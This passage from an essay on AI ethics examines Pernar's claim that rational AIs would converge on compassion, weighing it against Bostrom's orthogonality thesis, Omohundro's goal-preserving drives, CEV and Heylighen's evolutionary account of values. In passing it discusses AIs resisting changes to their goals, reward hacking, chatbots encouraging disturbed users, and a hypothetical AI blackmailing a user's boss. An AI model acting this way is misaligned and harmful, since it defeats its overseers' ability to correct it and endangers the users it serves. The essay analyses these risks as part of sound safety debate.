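When Robin made a similar point in 2009, Pernar agreed that no argument could persuade all possible minds, but replied that the minds people will build are a tiny subset of these. He argued that they will have a utility function and the ability to improve themselves, that self-improvement will require them to be rational, and that rationality will bring Omohundro's drives. This is a reasonable answer to the grey man example, since no sensible engineer would build a grey man into an AI. But it still relies on the drives to make an AI revise its goal, when they would make it keep its current one.

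A self-described moral realist commenting on Yudkowsky's essay had drawn a more consistent conclusion from Omohundro. The commenter argued that a utility maximizer never changes its utility function, so it can never change its mind about an ethical question, and building one would be a very big mistake. The commenter hoped instead for an AI that knew a lot about human moral opinions and could work out who was right. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would run to make that judgment, and where the code would come from.

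Tyler took a middle position. He thought relativism was dubious because nature favours some moralities over others, but that it might favour several equally. His test was to imagine rerunning the history of life. The relativists would be right if each run produced a very different morality, and the objectivists if the runs were highly similar. He expected a good deal of similarity. Unlike Pernar, he believed that people could build "handicapped superintelligences" that deviated dramatically from what nature favours, and that these could survive at least temporarily. *The Wirehead Problem*, an essay on his website, proposes an agent that actively defends its existing goals as the cure for counterfeit utility. He considered Pernar's position "bizarre and indefensible".

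Yudkowsky joined the 2009 discussion to answer Tyler, not Pernar. He asked why anyone should care about the mere physical fact that moralities converge. He imagined that nearly every species except humans turned out to prefer permanent bliss, with machines looking after them until the end of time, and saw no reason to call this a moral truth rather than a sad fact about alien psychology. Tyler answered that it would be a fact about morality in that world, since he used "morality" to mean whatever creatures value. Yudkowsky replied that morality in this sense had nothing to do with how he worked out what he should do.

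Pernar objected to this last remark. He quoted Turchin's claim that ethical teachings that contradict the plan of evolution will vanish from the world's memory, and said that once Yudkowsky understood the implications, it would have "everything to do with it". Turchin's claim is a prediction about which teachings will last, so a person who believed it might still defend a teaching they expected to vanish, as people have often fought for causes they thought would lose.

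## 2015 to 2026: Is designing a Friendly AI pointless or hopeless?

By 2015 Pernar was arguing that designing a Friendly AI's goals is pointless if moral realism is true, because an advanced AI will reason its way to the right goals by itself, and hopeless if moral realism is false, because nobody can then reason about morals at all.

Pernar brought his argument to AGI-15, the eighth conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Berlin in July 2015. The programme of the conference's *Workshop on Socioeconomic Implications* (2015) lists a contributed talk by him, "An Evolutionary Perspective on Transhuman Philosophy and AGI", and links to a PDF on his website. The conference proceedings, as listed in dblp's *8. AGI 2015*, include no paper by him. An archived Wikipedia article, *Friendly artificial intelligence*, cites what seems to be the same work as "The Evolutionary Perspective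 - a Transhuman Philosophy" and summarises the dilemma in two sentences. The account of the dilemma here relies on that summary, which may omit qualifications Pernar made.

The article compares his argument to Meno's paradox. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. Searching seems pointless for people who already know the answer, and hopeless for people who don't, because they wouldn't recognise it if they found it. Yet people do find things out, usually because they know something about what they are looking for. Someone who has forgotten a neighbour's name, for example, can still reject wrong suggestions and recognise the right one.

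The designers of an AI may likewise know enough about goodness to recognise a terrible outcome, even if they could never write down everything that matters. But this does not resolve Pernar's dilemma, which is about whether there is anything to know, rather than how much the searcher knows, as in Meno's puzzle.

### If there is a moral truth

Moral realism alone would not make design pointless. The AI would also have to discover the moral truth, act on it, and do both before causing serious harm.

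The dilemma understates the importance of timing. Ancient Greek geometers proved theorems that still hold while living in cities that kept slaves. If an AI's technical skill similarly outpaced its moral understanding, it might design a lethal virus before it worked out why it should not release one. Even if a designer only kept the AI harmless until then, the work would be well worth doing.

Even an AI that quickly found the moral truth might not care about it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the best-known version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A superintelligence could, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed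 a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom found some support in Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. This is separate from Hume's argument about *is* and *ought*, which Robin had used against Pernar in 2009. If Hume was right, an AI could believe every moral truth and go on counting sand. Philosophers still argue about this, and Bostrom did not want his thesis to depend on it. He wrote that even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

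Bostrom also argued that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if objective moral facts exist, any fully rational agent would understand them, and anyone who fully understands them must be moved to act on them. His reason was that an agent might be superb at means-ends reasoning and still lack some other faculty that moral understanding requires.

To distinguish intelligence from rationality, he borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future normally, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would rather undergo agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be very skilled at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

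This is awkward for Pernar, who had always made his claim about sufficiently *rational* minds. If being rational includes moral insight, he may be correct that every rational mind is compassionate, but people would then have to worry about minds that are clever and lack that insight.

A realist's best reply is that moral insight comes from general reasoning abilities, not a separate faculty. People understand why cruelty is wrong by following arguments, noticing inconsistencies and imagining being somebody else, and they use the same abilities to think about everything else. A superintelligence would have these abilities to a high degree. If moral understanding also motivates, nothing could be both superintelligent and indifferent to morality, and a large part of Bostrom's graph would be empty. He could save the orthogonality thesis only by defining intelligence so narrowly that the definition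 no longer covered the AIs people fear.

An AI that could outwit people at everything else could probably follow a moral argument too, but it might not act on it. A good con man knows which lies will hurt his victim most, and he could explain in court what was wrong with them. The realist may say that he doesn't *fully* understand, since otherwise he would stop. But then a mind can deceive people without full understanding, and an AI could be dangerous without it. To answer this, the realist would have to show that a mind without moral motivation must also be bad at something it needs, such as prediction or planning. Pernar tried to show this with his argument about co-existence, but it works only for an AI whose survival depends on others.

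Another realist argument is that programmers can't write out a complex final goal in full, so an AI with such a goal will have to learn it. Learning a final goal means reasoning about what the goal should be, and an AI that does this might well reject a bad one. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would mechanically carry out a long list of instructions. It is less reassuring about simple goals, such as making paperclips, which programmers may be able to specify themselves. An AI that learns its goal also needs something to learn from and some test of success. If its designers told it to find out what a tyrant wants, it could reason carefully about his wishes without rejecting them. Choosing a better source and a better test would be part of designing a Friendly AI.

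Bostrom and Omohundro both argued that an agent normally has reason to keep its final goals, but Bostrom also listed reasons it might change them, and one of these is more useful to Pernar. An agent that nobody trusts will miss out on profitable deals, so it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let its partners verify the change. In 2009 a commenter had worried that a ruthless AI would act kindly only while kindness benefited it. An AI that had really changed its goals would keep its word even after that, so competition could in principle produce a sincere change of character. But the AI would need partners worth dealing with, and they would need a way to inspect its goals.

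### If there is no moral truth

Pernar had been making the other half of his argument since at least 2009. In a LessWrong discussion that year, a commenter quoted a passage from his blog accusing moral relativists of inconsistency. Pernar wrote that if values are relative, any values a relativist wants to put into an AI are "utterly whimsical", and the relativist has no reason to want them there.

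The commenter happily agreed that his values were arbitrary. He said biology and evolution could explain how he got them, but "now that I have them they are mine". Pernar answered that anyone without an unobjectionable set of values would become a "deluded self serving optimizer". The commenter did not see why this would make him deluded, but accepted the rest of the description. He said he would build a machine that was very good at doing things he liked, and since he cared about other people, they would benefit too.

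Pernar had also written that if human morals are not universal, nobody could put a moral framework into an AI, because it would be "undecidable" which morals to use. This is very close to the 2015 claim that design is hopeless. Tim Tyler objected that Joe Bloggs could program the machine with his own preferences. Pernar conceded this but said the result would be moral only by circular logic.

That concession undermines most of the argument. If Joe can put his preferences into a machine, the task is possible, though it lacks an objective justification. An AI can be friendly without one. *Friendly artificial intelligence* explains that "friendly" is a technical term for agents that are safe and useful. An AI that cured diseases and left people free to run their own lives would qualify, even if nothing outside human minds made those things good.

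People also reason about values they do not consider universal. Suppose a village can afford to repair either its swimming pool or its chapel roof. Nobody thinks that every rational mind must prefer the pool. The villagers can still learn that the pool will cost twice as much as expected, or that most of its supporters mainly want somewhere for teenagers to go, which the chapel hall could provide. They can point out that the man who calls the roof a waste of money voted for a new bandstand last year. Some will change their minds and believe they had good reasons to.

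Pernar's complaint is stronger when many people have to share one AI. Joe's neighbour would want the machine to have her preferences. If there is no moral truth, they might still disagree after correcting every mistake of fact and logic, and no argument could then settle the matter. The people Joe dislikes would have little reason to feel reassured by a machine that is friendly to him. But people who share no universal ethics have often settled such disputes by voting or bargaining, because they preferred an imperfect agreement to a fight.

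### Whether CEV escapes the dilemma

CEV would replace Joe's preferences with humanity's extrapolated wishes, which avoids both halves of the dilemma. The AI acts on those wishes because its programmers built it to, so they do not have to hope that a moral truth will motivate it, and a moral truth does not have to exist. The Wikipedia article describes CEV as appealing to an "objective though contingent human nature". What people would want after long reflection is a question of fact, though the answer would differ for a species with a different psychology.

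CEV would miss a moral truth that humans could never accept, however long they thought about it. Suppose humanity ought to let fitter minds replace it. An AI that reasoned independently might discover this and act on it, but an AI running CEV would not. Most people would count that in CEV's favour, though a consistent moral realist ought to find it troubling. The realist would still need a way to tell whether the independent AI had discovered such a truth or made a terrible mistake, and human judgment couldn't help if humans could never accept the truth.

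None of this shows that anyone can build CEV, and Yudkowsky had no method for it. Bostrom noted that the orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible, and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a goal that respects humans. The project may still turn out to be hopeless, but for engineering reasons unrelated to whether moral realism is true.

### A newer argument from evolution

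Evolutionary arguments about AI values have continued, and not all of them favour Pernar. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, begins much as Pernar did. Organisms have to keep feeding and repairing themselves, and natural selection has removed those that did it badly. The survivors have internal substitutes for selection, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors". A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks human values grew out of many layers of these selectors. Because animals evolved to notice whatever mattered to their survival, their intelligence developed together with their values. He considers the orthogonality thesis's separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic.

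He also argues on computational grounds that an agent that tried to examine every possible consequence before deciding what mattered would never finish. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns, a chess game has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He concludes that any intelligence that works in the real world needs values to determine what it can ignore.

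Large language models learn to continue text by training on billions of documents written by people, and they absorb such values from those documents. If a user types "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with a condemnation. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

His view of natural selection is nearly the opposite of Pernar's. He argues that competition for resources makes organisms selfish, and he traces wars and palace coups to an evolved drive for dominance. He does not expect this drive in AI because people select AI for its usefulness, which tends to make it submissive. He worries instead that AI will be too eager to please and will encourage users' delusions. If he is right, the long struggle for survival that Pernar expected to produce compassion could instead give AIs a desire for power that they would otherwise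 lack.

The computational argument is less convincing as an objection to Bostrom. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences because they use shortcuts for judging positions, and those shortcuts have nothing to do with kindness. A paperclip maximizer could similarly use shortcuts for finding steel. Heylighen gives good reasons to think that an intelligent agent needs some values to guide its attention, but this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, under which those could be almost any values.

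His point about language models matters more in practice. Developers do not choose an AI at random from Bostrom's graph, and if the easiest way to build a general intelligence is to train it on human writing, it will probably start out much closer to human values than the sand counter. But people also write about fraud and revenge, and developers then train their models with rewards. Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a loophole to collect the reward without achieving the intended goal. He also wants guardrails to stop a helpful AI from, say, blackmailing a user's boss to save the user's job, so even his fairly optimistic view leaves work for designers.

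Heylighen also reports that language models seem to improve at moral reasoning as their general reasoning improves, which Pernar would have expected. But a model can answer moral dilemmas well and still behave badly. Heylighen attributes cases of psychosis and suicide to chatbots that encouraged disturbed users, and he admits that users may find ways around a model's guardrails. Developers respond with more training, in which they reward answers that people approve of, give the model a written "constitution" of ethical rules, and have experts try to provoke it into misbehaving so that they can correct the weaknesses they find. Heylighen adds that a model that keeps making the same moral mistake is easier to retrain than a person. Developers' choices clearly matter for these models, but Pernar's prediction was about minds far beyond human ability that have survived a long period of selection.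 Current models learned their habits from human writing and their developers' training, and they have not spent generations competing to survive while revising their own goals.
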